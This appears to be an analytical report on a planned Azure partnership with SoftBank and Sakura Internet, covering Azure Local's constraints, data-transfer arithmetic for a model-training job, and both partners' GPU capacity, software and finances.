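Disconnected mode gives the partner more control than any other design, but it removes much of the reason for using Azure. The joint release with Sakura Internet promised customers Azure's flexible scaling, but an isolated site can grow only as fast as the partner buys machines for it. According to Techzine, Azure OpenAI, the data platform Fabric and the database Cosmos DB are all unavailable in this mode. In *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (July 2026), the analyst Gaynor called the requirements "burdensome" and recommended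 the mode only for customers already invested in Azure Local and Azure's management tools.

Microsoft's eligibility rules may also exclude some of the companies' intended customers. A robot maker in an industrial city, for example, has a good internet connection, and its worry about competitors is not a regulatory restriction. A public body with classified files would have a much stronger case. The rules do let an organisation use a preferred partner to deploy and run the system, a role that could suit SoftBank or Sakura Internet.

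Microsoft charges by the number of physical processor cores under management, on an annual term with monthly payments. The smallest permitted management cluster has 72 cores, not counting GPU servers. A partner that wanted to sell GPU time by the hour would have to measure and bill each customer's use itself.

#### The problem of the GPUs

Azure Local runs only on approved hardware, which may be the biggest obstacle to using it for the April plan. When Microsoft extended Azure Local's GPU support, it named Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 in specific servers from Dell, HPE and Lenovo. That chip suits many uses, including graphics and running trained models. In November 2026, Salvator again named it as the data-centre GPU that hardware partners would bring to Azure Local, alongside small Nvidia computers for robots and factories.

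SoftBank's platform uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 GPUs work together, and Sakura Internet's GPUs include H200s and B200s. In these announcements, Microsoft and Nvidia mention the GB200 rack only as part of Microsoft's own cloud, and they list neither it nor Sakura Internet's chips as hardware for Azure Local. Microsoft could still approve such machines, and Phillips referred to support for "the latest GPUs". Unless Microsoft approves them, a partner would have to buy new servers to use Azure Local, whereas the April plan was about the GPUs it already runs.

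The software is also geared more towards inference, which means running finished models, than towards training. The large-model feature that Phillips announced in February, part of a product called Foundry Local, is for inference, and Microsoft offered it only to qualified customers. In May 2025 Microsoft described how Azure's version of Kubernetes could support inference, fine-tuning and training in isolated networks. But nearly a year later Microsoft still listed Kubernetes as a preview feature in disconnected mode, so a manufacturer might hesitate to use it for an expensive training run.

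Microsoft's announcement is another reason to doubt that Azure Local is the basis of the partnerships. It described the partners' GPUs and Azure Local in separate passages, and presented Azure Local as an option for infrastructure that customers control themselves.

### One training job, from the factory to the bill

Suppose a robot maker wants to adapt a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which are together called its weights. The company has 50 TB of camera footage, force readings and product drawings. It uses a cluster at the partner's site, manages the cluster through Arc and has a private link to Azure's Tokyo region.

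| Step | At the partner's site | In Azure | Across the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the data | Raw data | Nothing, if the factory sends the data straight to the partner | Nothing, or 50 TB if the data start in Azure |
| 2. Load the model | Original weights | A second copy, if the model comes from Azure storage | 140 GB of weights, if they come from Azure |
| 3. Submit the job | Software for the job | Identity records, access rights and the job's description | Instructions and perhaps a few gigabytes of software |
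| 4. Train the model | Raw data, changing weights, test prompts and full logs | Job status and any logs the customer chooses to send | Status reports and those logs |
| 5. Use the model | Finished weights, and prompts while the model answers them | Prompts and answers, if the application runs in Azure | Prompts and answers |
| 6. Pay for it | Record of GPU hours | Account details, and the bill if Microsoft issues it | GPU hours, if the partner reports them to Microsoft |

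The footage and the weights are fairly easy to keep at the partner's site, because the customer decides where to store them and the job doesn't require a copy in Azure. In this example, the engineer's identity record has to be in Azure because the engineer signs in there. That record can show who worked on a project and when, but not what the camera filmed.

Prompts are harder to keep out of Azure. A prompt might consist of a camera image and an instruction to pick up a part, and the image could show an unreleased product as clearly as the training footage does. In the joint release, the applications run in an Azure environment. If the robot maker's application runs on Microsoft's servers, each prompt has to pass through them to reach the partner's GPUs. Those servers could all be in Japan, which would satisfy data residency, but Microsoft would still handle the company's data. To avoid this,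 the company could run the application on the partner's machines too, or have the factory send prompts there directly.

Logs can also expose confidential information. A status report with GPU temperatures is harmless, but an error message might include a file name that reveals an unannounced product, and some applications record whole prompts to help developers find faults. The robot maker should decide which logs may go to Azure before it starts the job, since a default setting might send more than the company wants to share.

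Staff who run the partner's machines might be able to see data while the GPUs process it. Sakura Internet and the privacy-technology company Acompany have tested a way to prevent this during inference, according to クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026).

If Microsoft issued the bill, the partner would have to send it each customer's GPU hours. A sudden rise in those hours could suggest a large new project, but the bill would not need to include any of the customer's own data.

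### Where the data should sit

The robot maker should store its raw data next to the GPUs and leave it there. It can move the weights much more freely because they are smaller.

At two bytes per parameter, a common format for AI models, the weights take up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB.

Network speeds are in bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so 140 GB is 1,120 gigabits. A link running at a full 10 gigabits per second needs

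1,120 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds.

For the raw data, 50 TB is 400,000 gigabits, and the same link needs

400,000 ÷ 10 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

| Link speed | 140 GB of weights | 50 TB of raw data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 4.6 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 112 seconds | 11 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 11 seconds | 67 minutes |

These are the best possible times, because real links carry other traffic and lose some capacity to overhead, and storage may not deliver files fast enough. At 70 percent of full speed, the 10-gigabit link would take 160 seconds to transfer the weights and about 16 hours to transfer the data.

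Eleven hours, or even 16, is acceptable for a one-time transfer. But if the data stay in Azure and the GPUs fetch them over the link during training, the same data may have to cross it repeatedly, because training often goes through a dataset several times. Three passes would move 150 TB and take at least 33 hours, unless the partner kept a local copy after the first pass, in which case the data would be at the partner's site anyway. A 10-gigabit link carries 1.25 GB per second, or about 20 MB per second for each of 64 GPUs, which could easily leave expensive chips waiting for video.

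Splitting the training itself between Azure and the partner would be far worse. A common method of training all of a model's parameters needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights and the values used to adjust them, or 1,120 GB for this model. A server with eight 141 GB H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB, which leaves almost no room for the data. The job would therefore need several servers, which would have to exchange their adjustments at every step.

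Those adjustments are about as large as the weights. If half the servers were in Azure and half at the partner's site, each step would involve sending around 140 GB in each direction, which takes 112 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. A training run can have thousands of steps. According to Microsoft's guide, each of the eight GPUs in one type of Azure H100 server has its own 400-gigabit connection. Together, these connections could move the same 140 GB in about a third of a second. In a GB300 NVL72, the successor to SoftBank's racks, the connections among the GPUs carry more than 130 TB per second in total, by Microsoft's figures, or about 100,000 times as much as the 10-gigabit link. A service that combined Microsoft's GPUs with a partner's could run different jobs at the two sites, but it should keep each training job at a single site.

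To resume an interrupted training job, the customer needs a backup of the optimizer's working values as well as the weights, which total about 980 GB if it trains every parameter. Sending that to Azure takes 13 minutes. One such backup an hour would use more than a fifth of the link's capacity, so it makes sense to save most backups locally.

The robot maker could reduce all this by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. If the additions came to half a percent of the model, they would take up 0.7 GB and cross the link in about half a second. The raw data would still be 50 TB, so the best place to keep it would not change.

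Data transfer charges may also affect the choice. Azure generally charges for data that leaves its regions. Sakura Internet told a government working group in May 2026 that it does not charge for data transfer on Sakura no Cloud. Sakura would have to confirm whether that applied to GPUs used through Azure.

For prompts, distance matters more than capacity. Sakura no Cloud has zones in Tokyo and in Ishikari, roughly 800 kilometres away. Light in an optical fibre takes at least 8 milliseconds to make the round trip, and network equipment adds to the delay. Users wouldn't notice this delay when asking a model to plan a task. A distant data centre is less suitable for the split-second corrections of a moving robot arm, which should run in the factory.

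Microsoft is extending Azure Local to Nvidia's small Jetson computers for such work, according to Salvator. The most capable of them, Jetson Thor, has 128 GB of memory, so the 140 GB model would not fit. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up only 70 GB but would probably be less accurate. The robot maker could also use the large model to train a smaller one. Either way, the finished model would move from the partner's site to the factory.

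Because the weights transfer so quickly, the robot maker could train at the partner's site and run the finished model anywhere, including on Microsoft's own GPUs. But an intruder or a careless administrator with permission to export the model could also copy it over the 10-gigabit link in less than two minutes.

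## What SoftBank's data centres and services show it can contribute

SoftBank could supply an Azure service from machines it already runs. Since 2023 it has installed more than 11,000 Nvidia GPUs, written software that divides them among customers, and worked with Oracle to open a cloud for sensitive data. However, it has not announced that it will reserve any GPUs for Azure customers, and several other users want them, including its own subsidiary.

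### The GPUs installed so far

SoftBank's AI computing platform began operating in September 2023 with about 2,000 Nvidia Ampere GPUs. In October 2024, SoftBank finished installing about 4,000 GPUs of the next generation, Hopper (SoftBank, 2024). In July 2025, it added more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs in DGX B200 servers, bringing the total above 10,000 (SoftBank, 2025). On 22 December 2025, it opened another part of the platform with 1,224 Blackwell GPUs in 17 GB200 NVL72 racks, designed to grow to more than 4,000 GPUs.

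| Installed | GPUs | Exaflops added | Petaflops per GPU | Nvidia's half-precision rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 2,000 Ampere | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| October 2024 | About 4,000 Hopper | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| July 2025 | Over 4,000 Blackwell (B200) | 9.0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| December 2025, when complete | Over 4,000 Blackwell (GB200) | 10.6 | 2.65 | 2.5 |

(A petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops. The speeds per GPU use the rounded GPU counts, so they are approximate.)

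The 10.6 exaflops that SoftBank quotes for the December platform is the speed it expects from the complete system of more than 4,000 GPUs. *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025), from the SoftBank subsidiary SB Intuitions, gives the speed and both GPU counts in one sentence, so this is easy to miss.

SoftBank did not specify the numerical precision, which matters because a Blackwell GPU can do twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia's ratings point to half precision, the 16-bit arithmetic that METI used in its subsidy rules. At that precision, one GPU in a GB200 rack reaches 2.5 petaflops, so a rack of 72 reaches 0.18 exaflops. The full system would then need

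10.6 ÷ 0.18 = about 59 racks, or 4,248 GPUs,

which fits SoftBank's "more than 4,000". Its figures for the older machines also match half precision. On the same basis, the first 17 racks provide about 3.1 exaflops, less than a third of the advertised speed.

If SoftBank still runs all its older machines, its total is about 16.8 exaflops, and the two Blackwell systems provide almost three-quarters of it. Completing the December platform would raise the total to 24.3 exaflops, slightly below the goal of 25.7 that SoftBank had set by October 2024. Searches found no announcement that SoftBank has added racks since December.

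These speeds are theoretical, but SoftBank has also benchmarked one of the systems. In November 2025 the B200 system, which SoftBank calls CHIE-4, ranked first in Japan and fifth in the world on the HPL-MxP benchmark, according to SoftBank (2025). The benchmark measures how fast a computer solves a very large set of linear equations, and lets it do much of the work at low precision, as AI software does. A high score requires thousands of GPUs to work together, so this is good evidence that SoftBank can run a machine of that size. The GB200 racks are newer, and SoftBank has published no comparable result for them.

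### Sakai, Tomakomai and the subsidies

When SoftBank announced its two Blackwell systems, it did not name the buildings that house them. Oladimeji (2026), in *SoftBank to Roll out “AI Data Center GPU Cloud” Platform in Japan*, noted that the company had not disclosed which sites would host its new GPU service either. An Azure customer concerned about earthquake risk or network delay would need to ask where the hardware is.

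Most of SoftBank's planned growth is at two other sites, Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, and Sakai, in Osaka Prefecture. In May 2026 the company adopted a five-year plan to start earning money from its computing platform and from AI data centres at both sites, which would sell GPU cloud and sovereign cloud services. Sakai is the larger project and the centre of the plan in SoftBank's *Activating AI for Society* (2026). SoftBank intends to build a 140-megawatt data centre there, able to house 110 exaflops of computing, and a battery factory on the same site.

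If SoftBank also measures the 110 exaflops at half precision, that is more than six times its current capacity. But in a footnote, SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings* (2026) describes that computing infrastructure as "currently under development" and the 140 megawatts as its assumed power requirement. The summary gives no opening date or GPU count for either site. Miyakawa has also said that SoftBank will build gigawatt-scale data centres in Japan "as soon as preparations are in place". An Azure service that starts in the next year or so would therefore have to rely mainly on SoftBank's existing machines.

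SoftBank did not disclose how much subsidy it had received from METI when it announced the two Blackwell systems. Under the 2024 rules, the ceiling for a company of its size is roughly ¥2.6 billion per exaflops, or around ¥50 billion for the B200 system and a complete GB200 system, which total 19.6 exaflops. The approved maximum for those machines was probably lower, because a Blackwell GPU is more than twice as fast as a Hopper, and METI's allowance for chips due in 2024 was only 150 percent.

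SoftBank has said it will rent the platform to companies and research institutions in Japan, in line with METI's wish to help outside developers. Selling GPU time through Azure would be one way to reach these customers.

### How Infrinia allocates GPUs to customers

In January, SoftBank (2026) announced Infrinia AI Cloud OS, software for sharing its GPUs. The software's two main services are "Kubernetes as a Service", which gives a customer its own cluster to manage, and "Inference as a Service", which runs a finished model for the customer.

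Suppose the robot maker wants to adapt its 70-billion-parameter model and asks for eight GPUs in a GB200 rack. A rack contains 18 servers with four GPUs each, so the robot maker needs two servers. Together, the eight GPUs have nearly 1,500 GB of memory, enough for the roughly 1,120 GB the training job needs. Infrinia then has to turn the two servers into a private cluster.

The software first prepares the machines. According to the Business Wire version of the January announcement, it automates every layer from the servers' basic hardware settings and storage to the operating system, GPU drivers, network and Kubernetes. An operator would otherwise need specialists to configure these layers and keep them compatible.

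Infrinia also has to separate the customer's GPUs from the other 64 in the rack. In older servers, Nvidia's fastest connection, NVLink, usually links only the GPUs inside one machine, so an operator can keep customers apart by renting out whole servers. In a GB200 rack, NVLink joins all 72 GPUs, and a GPU can use the memory of a GPU in another server. This makes large jobs faster, but different customers' GPUs then share the same connections. Infrinia changes the NVLink connections and memory sharing through software. For the robot maker, it could group the eight GPUs and exclude the rest. It also encrypts communication within clusters and separates each customer's cluster from the others.

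Once the cluster is ready, the customer can run its jobs on it through Kubernetes. When the customer returns the GPUs, Infrinia can regroup them for the next customer.

A company that only wants to use a finished model can avoid most of this. It chooses a model, and the inference service sets up the GPUs and provides an address where applications send prompts. The service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer could switch an application written for OpenAI's models to a model on SoftBank's GPUs with few changes. That would suit companies that already run such applications on Azure.

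Infrinia has interfaces to a data centre's customer portal, customer records and billing system, which SoftBank designed so that operators could add Infrinia to their own GPU services. Microsoft and SoftBank could perhaps use these interfaces to send orders from Azure to SoftBank's machines and report each customer's GPU hours back. They would still have to agree on who gets GPUs when there are too few. Infrinia can divide a rack in many ways, but SoftBank has published no rules on whether a Sarashina training run, a direct customer or an Azure customer would get priority.

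### Did the GPU cloud launch in October?

AI Data Center GPU Cloud, which entered beta in May 2026, combines Infrinia with high-speed storage and SoftBank's GPUs, including the GB200 racks. SoftBank planned the commercial launch for October.

It is unclear whether SoftBank met that date. In July, it still planned to launch in October and had begun using the beta within its own group, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、「AIデータセンター GPUクラウド」2026年10月提供開始* (2026). At its results briefing on 4 August, SoftBank (2026) described Infrinia as available in Japan in beta. Searches up to early December found neither an announcement of the commercial launch nor news of a delay. SoftBank usually announces such openings, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the launch was delayed. Until SoftBank confirms a launch, it is safest to treat the service as a beta.

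Miyakawa also gave a fiscal 2027 target for launching Infrinia services, but he was discussing SoftBank's expansion in the United States, so the later date probably does not mean that the company has postponed the Japanese service.

Yaskawa's work on object-handling robots shows that the beta has already supported a company outside the group. SoftBank's *AI Data Center GPU Cloud Supports the Learning Loop for Physical AI* describes a development tool that SoftBank built on the service and applied to Yaskawa's system with Nvidia. The tool puts into a single system the steps of a learning loop, in which repeated training improves a robot's behaviour. SoftBank and Yaskawa demonstrated the result in July. This is close to the physical AI work that the Azure plan is meant to attract. But Yaskawa was a partner in a joint demonstration, so its experience is weak evidence of the price, waiting times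 or support an ordinary customer would get.

Companies could already rent GPUs from SoftBank, which listed "AI Data Center GPU Server" among its business services in November 2025 (SoftBank, 2025). The new cloud would let SoftBank rent out smaller amounts of GPU capacity more easily and take it back when a customer finishes.

In RCR Wireless' *SoftBank targets sovereign AI demand in Japan*, a SoftBank spokesperson said that the large cloud companies offer standardised global platforms, while SoftBank would adapt its services to Japanese businesses. If SoftBank and Microsoft connect the GPU cloud to Azure, SoftBank will have to decide which customers to serve directly and which to leave to the joint service.

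### The Oracle cloud as a working model

Cloud PF Type A shows that SoftBank can run an American company's cloud software in its own buildings. SoftBank announced the service in October 2025 and said it would manage and operate the data and systems entirely within Japan (SoftBank, 2025). It opened the eastern region on schedule and the western one a day early, according to クラウド Watch.

Oracle designed its Alloy software for companies that want to become cloud providers. The software lets SoftBank offer more than 200 of Oracle's cloud and AI services under its own name while keeping control of data and operations. But SoftBank still depends on Oracle to develop the software.

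Customers can also use Sarashina there. SoftBank announced the start of the Sarashina services in eastern Japan on 30 June and planned to extend them to the west in October, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026). It planned tools for proofreading text, drafting reports and helping programmers, and software agents that work together on a problem. An organisation can use these with its confidential documents without sending the documents to a model hosted abroad.

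| | Cloud PF Type A | Azure plan |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | SoftBank | SoftBank |
| Cloud software | Oracle supplies it, SoftBank runs it | Microsoft supplies and runs Azure; SoftBank might run Infrinia on the GPUs |
| Control plane | SoftBank | Probably Microsoft, at least in part |
| Who sells the service | SoftBank | Not disclosed |
| Status | Open in eastern and western Japan | No launch date |

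The most important difference is the control plane, the system through which customers open accounts and order services. SoftBank manages it on the Oracle-based Cloud PF Type A. Under the Azure plan, Microsoft would probably handle at least customers' identities and some of their instructions. This would be more convenient for existing Azure customers but would give SoftBank less control than it has over Type A.

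SoftBank and Microsoft could follow the Oracle model more closely if SoftBank ran Azure Local, but neither company has announced this, and Microsoft would first have to approve the GB200 racks. The Oracle service is therefore evidence of SoftBank's ability as an operator but only limited evidence of how an Azure service would work.

Infrinia runs only SoftBank's GPU service, not Cloud PF Type A, the sovereign cloud due in April 2026. Press coverage has sometimes confused the two projects. RCR Wireless' *SoftBank delivers record revenue, maps telco strategy beyond traditional services* described the sovereign cloud as a product of the Infrinia team. Miyakawa may have encouraged the confusion by calling Infrinia "a weapon for the future" while discussing competition with overseas cloud operators. SoftBank has said that Cloud PF Type A will also support GPUs, but has not specified how many or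 whether they will come from the same pool as the GPU service.

### Sales and networks since the 2023 alliance

SoftBank and Microsoft Japan announced an alliance on 2 August 2023, mainly to sell office software and cloud services. SoftBank would combine Microsoft 365, Azure and OpenAI's models on Azure with its own mobile, fixed-line and voice networks, and sell them together to organisations in different industries. Microsoft invited SoftBank to test Copilot early, and SoftBank planned to use that experience in its proposals to corporate customers.

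The alliance did not cover GPUs for Azure customers, and SoftBank only began operating its first AI platform the following month. But the alliance gave SoftBank experience selling Microsoft's products and using Azure, which would help in a joint service. A sales team that already supplies a manufacturer with phone lines and Microsoft 365 could also offer it GPUs.

SoftBank's corporate business is large, with Enterprise segment sales of ¥260.4 billion in April to June 2026. In July, SoftBank extended to 3,000 firms a service that helps companies fix software vulnerabilities, and it has a team of 1,000 people working on it. Many of the firms operate critical infrastructure, and some may also need to keep data in Japan. SoftBank has not said whether any of them have asked for GPUs through Azure.

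SoftBank's network could be a more distinctive contribution. In March 2026, SoftBank (2026) presented a plan called Telco AI Cloud, in which large data centres would do most of the training and smaller computing sites in its telecommunications network would run models that must respond quickly. Infrinia would manage both. For the robot maker, SoftBank could train a model on the GB200 racks, then run it near the factory to reduce delay. SoftBank and the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson have completed a trial in which robots passed some of their AI processing to computers in the network. SoftBank is also working with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to put similar technology in data centres on industrial sites.

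Sakura Internet has no mobile network of its own, so only SoftBank could bring this to the Azure plan. But neither SoftBank nor Microsoft mentioned these smaller sites in April, and most of the network plan is still in development.

### Who else wants the GPUs

SB Intuitions is the first competitor for SoftBank's computing capacity. SoftBank gave it first use of the B200 system in July 2025 and also intended the GB200 platform to support Sarashina. SB Intuitions had built models with about 460 billion parameters in the year to March 2025, and it planned to keep training several versions of a 70-billion-parameter commercial model.

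A rough calculation shows how much capacity such work can take. Training a model typically requires about six calculations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. For a model that uses all of its 460 billion parameters on every token, this comes to

6 × 460 billion × 9.2 trillion = about 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations.

The B200 system has a peak speed of 9 exaflops and might sustain 40 percent of that in a long training run. At that rate, the job would occupy all 4,000 GPUs for about 82 days. Some models use only part of their parameters on each token and need much less computation, but developers also make repeated test runs and often train on more text than the rule suggests. Training a single large model could therefore make thousands of GPUs unavailable to customers for months.

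The government has given SoftBank a reason to train larger models. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state will provide up to ¥1 trillion over five years for a consortium led by SoftBank to develop a Japanese foundation model. The project will receive ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, and further payments depend on progress. Some of that money may pay for new machines, which could add to Japan's computing capacity. If the project uses existing GPUs instead, it will compete for them with Azure customers and other users.

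Running finished models will also take more capacity. Miyakawa expects AI to shift from training toward inference over the next five years, as robots and self-driving vehicles become common. Training a model eventually ends, but a company that uses the model in its daily operations keeps needing GPUs. SoftBank will also need GPUs for its own AI services, such as Crystal intelligence, which it plans to sell to its corporate customers.

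SoftBank's sales targets suggest that it expects little spare capacity. Sales in its Cloud & AI business were ¥255.8 billion in the year to March 2026, and the company forecasts growth of 30 percent a year to fiscal 2027, according to SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings* (2026) for the first quarter. Two years at that rate would add about ¥177 billion. 李 reported in *软银Q1营业利润3023亿日元超预期、净利润承压，AI与云业务预计维持30%增长* a sales target of about ¥174 billion for Japanese AI data centres over the next two years. The two figures are so close that SoftBank may expect nearly all the growth to come from its data centres.

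Azure customers could contribute to those sales, but 李 attributed the target mainly to computing infrastructure and colocation, in which customers rent space and power for their own machines. Colocation earns money without adding GPUs that SoftBank can rent out, and the space and electricity sold this way at Sakai would be unavailable for SoftBank's own racks.

SoftBank's American business competes with its Japanese operations for money and staff more than for GPUs. SoftBank set up SB Neo in July 2026 and owns 51 percent of it, and its parent owns the rest. SB Neo is due to start renting out computing power in the United States in fiscal 2027, and its intended customers include hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (SoftBank Group, 2026). To fund it, SoftBank was considering loans secured only on the project, which would limit the effect on its Japanese budget. SoftBank has also set aside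 ¥1 trillion for strategic investments, including in AI.

SB Neo shows that SoftBank is willing to supply companies like Microsoft. According to 李, SB Neo will expand as orders come in and prioritise long-term purchase contracts. A similar contract in Japan would give SoftBank a reason to install GPUs specifically for Azure, but neither company has announced one.

### Capacity that exists and capacity reserved for Azure

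| | GPUs | Speed at half precision |
|---|---|---|
| Installed by December 2025 | More than 11,000 | About 16.8 exaflops |
| Still to come on the GB200 platform | About 3,000 | About 7.5 exaflops |
| Planned for Sakai | Not disclosed | 110 exaflops, if SoftBank counts it the same way |
| Publicly reserved for Azure customers | None | None |

SoftBank could run a small Azure service on its existing equipment. One GB200 rack is less than 6 percent of the December platform and would have enough memory for nine jobs like the robot maker's at once. A one-rack trial would hardly affect SB Intuitions or other customers.

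A large service would be harder to accommodate. A contract the size of Sakura Internet's, which covers about 1,100 B200 GPUs, would take about 90 percent of the 1,224 GPUs that SoftBank's GB200 platform had at launch. SoftBank has not published how many of its GPUs are in use, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could meet such an order now or would first have to buy more racks.

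## What Sakura Internet's GPU services and accounts show it can contribute

Sakura Internet has little GPU capacity to sell through Azure until new machines arrive in 2027. It has installed about 5,400 GPUs since January 2024, which would be plenty for an Azure service, but its president, Kunihiro Tanaka, wrote in July 2026 that all of them were in use. An Azure sales channel would have helped a great deal a year earlier, when the company had more GPUs than its customers needed. It ended that financial year with an operating loss.

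### What customers can rent

The company's GPU services differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to the customer.

| Service | What the customer gets | Who runs the software |
|---|---|---|
| Koukaryoku PHY | Whole physical GPU servers | Customer |
| Sakura ONE | A managed cluster for developing LLMs | Sakura Internet runs the cluster, the customer its own jobs |
| Koukaryoku VRT | A virtual machine with GPUs, by the hour | Customer |
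| Koukaryoku DOK | GPU time for a packaged program | Sakura Internet, except for the program itself |
| Sakura AI Engine | Ready-made models reached through an interface | Sakura Internet |
| AI Engine Private Edition | The customer's own model on dedicated GPUs, reached through an interface | Sakura Internet |

The robot maker's training job needs about 1,120 GB of GPU memory, so it would take at least two H100 or H200 servers. On Koukaryoku PHY, the firm's engineers would have to connect those servers, install the training software and restart the job after a fault. Sakura ONE would spare them much of this work, because Sakura Internet built the cluster for LLM development and manages it. Once the model was ready, the firm could put it on the Private Edition and send it prompts from its factory software.

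The ordinary AI Engine is simpler, but the customer depends on Sakura Internet's choice of models. In October 2026, the company announced on its cloud site, さくらのクラウド, that it would withdraw one model, Kimi-K2.6, and planned to open public previews of two others. Chinese developers made all three. Running them in Japan keeps prompts in the country, but a customer that had built an application around Kimi would have to retest it with another model. A manufacturer running a production line would probably prefer to host its own model.

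Whole servers and hosted models look like the easiest services to connect to Azure. Customers could probably add the servers to Azure themselves through Arc, and an application in Azure needs only an address and a login to use a hosted model. Sakura ONE would take more work because Sakura Internet runs the cluster and would have to decide which instructions to accept from Azure. The company has not said which of these services, if any, it is discussing with Microsoft.

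### The GPUs and where they are

In its annual results presentation, SAKURA internet's *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026), the company lists its spending on AI equipment by date and separately charts how many GPUs it installed. Matching the two gives this picture:

| In service from | Type | GPUs | Spending | Spending per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | H100 | 2,000 | ¥11.5 billion | ¥5.8 million |
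| December 2024 | H100 | 840 | ¥5.0 billion | ¥6.0 million |
| June 2025 | H200 | 1,072 | ¥7.9 billion | ¥7.4 million |
| August 2025 | B200 | About 400 | ¥5.3 billion | ¥13 million |
| February 2026 | B200 | About 1,100 | ¥13.5 billion | ¥12 million |

The match between counts and GPU types is inferred from the dates. The cost per GPU rises with each new generation, which supports the match, but the spending also covers some other equipment.

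By Nvidia's half-precision ratings, the 3,912 H100s and H200s provide about 3.9 exaflops and the 1,500 B200s about 3.4. Together they provide roughly 7.2 exaflops, a little over 40 percent of SoftBank's total. The H200 is no faster than the H100 on this measure but has more memory, which helps with large models. In June, Sakura Internet used H200 servers from Koukaryoku PHY for its test of hiding data from data-centre staff during inference.

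Sakura Internet owns the land and building of its data centre in Ishikari, Hokkaido, and leases floors at three sites in Tokyo and one in Osaka, according to Bridge Salon. The difference matters to a customer that plans to stay for years. Among the risks in its June securities report, Sakura Internet says that either side can end some of its data-centre leases on three months' notice, and that it would then have to pay to remove its equipment.

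The company does not publish how many GPUs each site has, but much of the recent growth was probably at Ishikari. It opened the first container-type data centre there in June 2025, when it added the H200s, and a second phase in February 2026, when it added the larger batch of B200s. In these containers, liquid carries heat directly away from the chips. The main building, which opened in 2011, uses cold outside air instead. The whole site has run on renewable electricity since 2023.

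In April 2026 Sakura Internet still had room for more GPUs in its data centres, so its main constraint is the number of GPUs it has. It can add these faster than it could add buildings, provided it can pay for the GPUs and Nvidia can deliver them.

### How idle GPUs led to a loss

GPU sales fell by half between the first and second quarters of 2025, just before hundreds of new machines arrived. Dividing each quarter's sales by the number of GPUs installed at its end gives a rough measure of how hard the machines were working:

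| Quarter | GPU infrastructure sales | GPUs installed | Sales per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | ¥2.70 billion | 2,840 | ¥950,000 |
| April–June 2025 | ¥1.36 billion | 3,912 | ¥350,000 |
| July–September 2025 | ¥1.46 billion | About 4,300 | ¥340,000 |
| October–December 2025 | ¥1.82 billion | About 4,300 | ¥420,000 |
| January–March 2026 | ¥3.51 billion | About 5,400 | ¥650,000 |
| Average quarter in the April 2026 forecast | ¥4.60 billion | About 5,400 | ¥850,000 |

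These figures slightly understate how much the machines are used. The accounts count only whole servers and Sakura ONE as GPU infrastructure, but some GPUs serve the hourly and model services, whose sales are recorded elsewhere. The H200s also entered service only in June 2025, and the last batch of B200s in February 2026. But neither point comes close to explaining a fall of almost two-thirds.

The end of a large contract was the main cause of the shortfall in GPU sales, according to Bridge Salon. Competition was also pushing down the prices Sakura Internet could charge. At the October 2025 results briefing, Tanaka said the new B200s were hard to sell because few customers needed that much performance immediately, 茶山 reported. The company cut its forecast twice during the year, and Tanaka posted publicly that it had spare GPUs.

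Management presented this more favorably in its half-year report, さくらインターネット's *第27期中間報告書* (2025). It attributed the operating loss of ¥920 million for April to September 2025 to strategic investment made ahead of sales, and denied that the business had become structurally less profitable. It also correctly noted that GPU sales had grown 25.9 percent from a year earlier, but the GPU business was still starting up then. GPU sales had fallen 38 percent from the previous six months.

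Most of a GPU's cost stays the same whether or not anyone rents it. The owner spreads the purchase price over several years as depreciation. In the year to March 2026, Sakura Internet's depreciation and lease costs rose from ¥5.4 billion to ¥8.1 billion, while its GPU infrastructure sales rose by only ¥1.4 billion. Total sales reached a record ¥35.3 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of ¥4.1 billion the year before to a loss of ¥403 million.

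The company reported an ordinary profit of ¥105 million, a measure that includes interest and other non-operating items. It booked ¥617 million in subsidies from METI's cloud programme as non-operating income, without which it would have made an ordinary loss of about ¥510 million.

### The recovery and the GPUs already committed

The recovery began in February 2026, when a large Japanese company took the roughly 1,100 B200s that Sakura Internet had just installed. People close to Sakura Internet described the deal to 茶山 as a narrow escape. A national institution then placed an order worth about ¥3.8 billion, which Sakura Internet announced on 13 April and included in its forecast for the year, according to japanir.jp's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large Order for Generative AI* (2026). In May the National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, placed another worth about ¥2.5 billion.

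Demand also came from smaller AI developers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI chose Koukaryoku PHY for its project in Geniac, a government-backed programme for developing generative AI, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. The number of GPUs involved is not public.

Sakura Internet's sales rose 48.6 percent from a year earlier to ¥11.1 billion in April to June 2026, and it made an operating profit of ¥1.23 billion, according to Quartr's *SAKURA Internet (3778) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). The company raised its full-year operating profit forecast from ¥1.5 billion to ¥2.5 billion.

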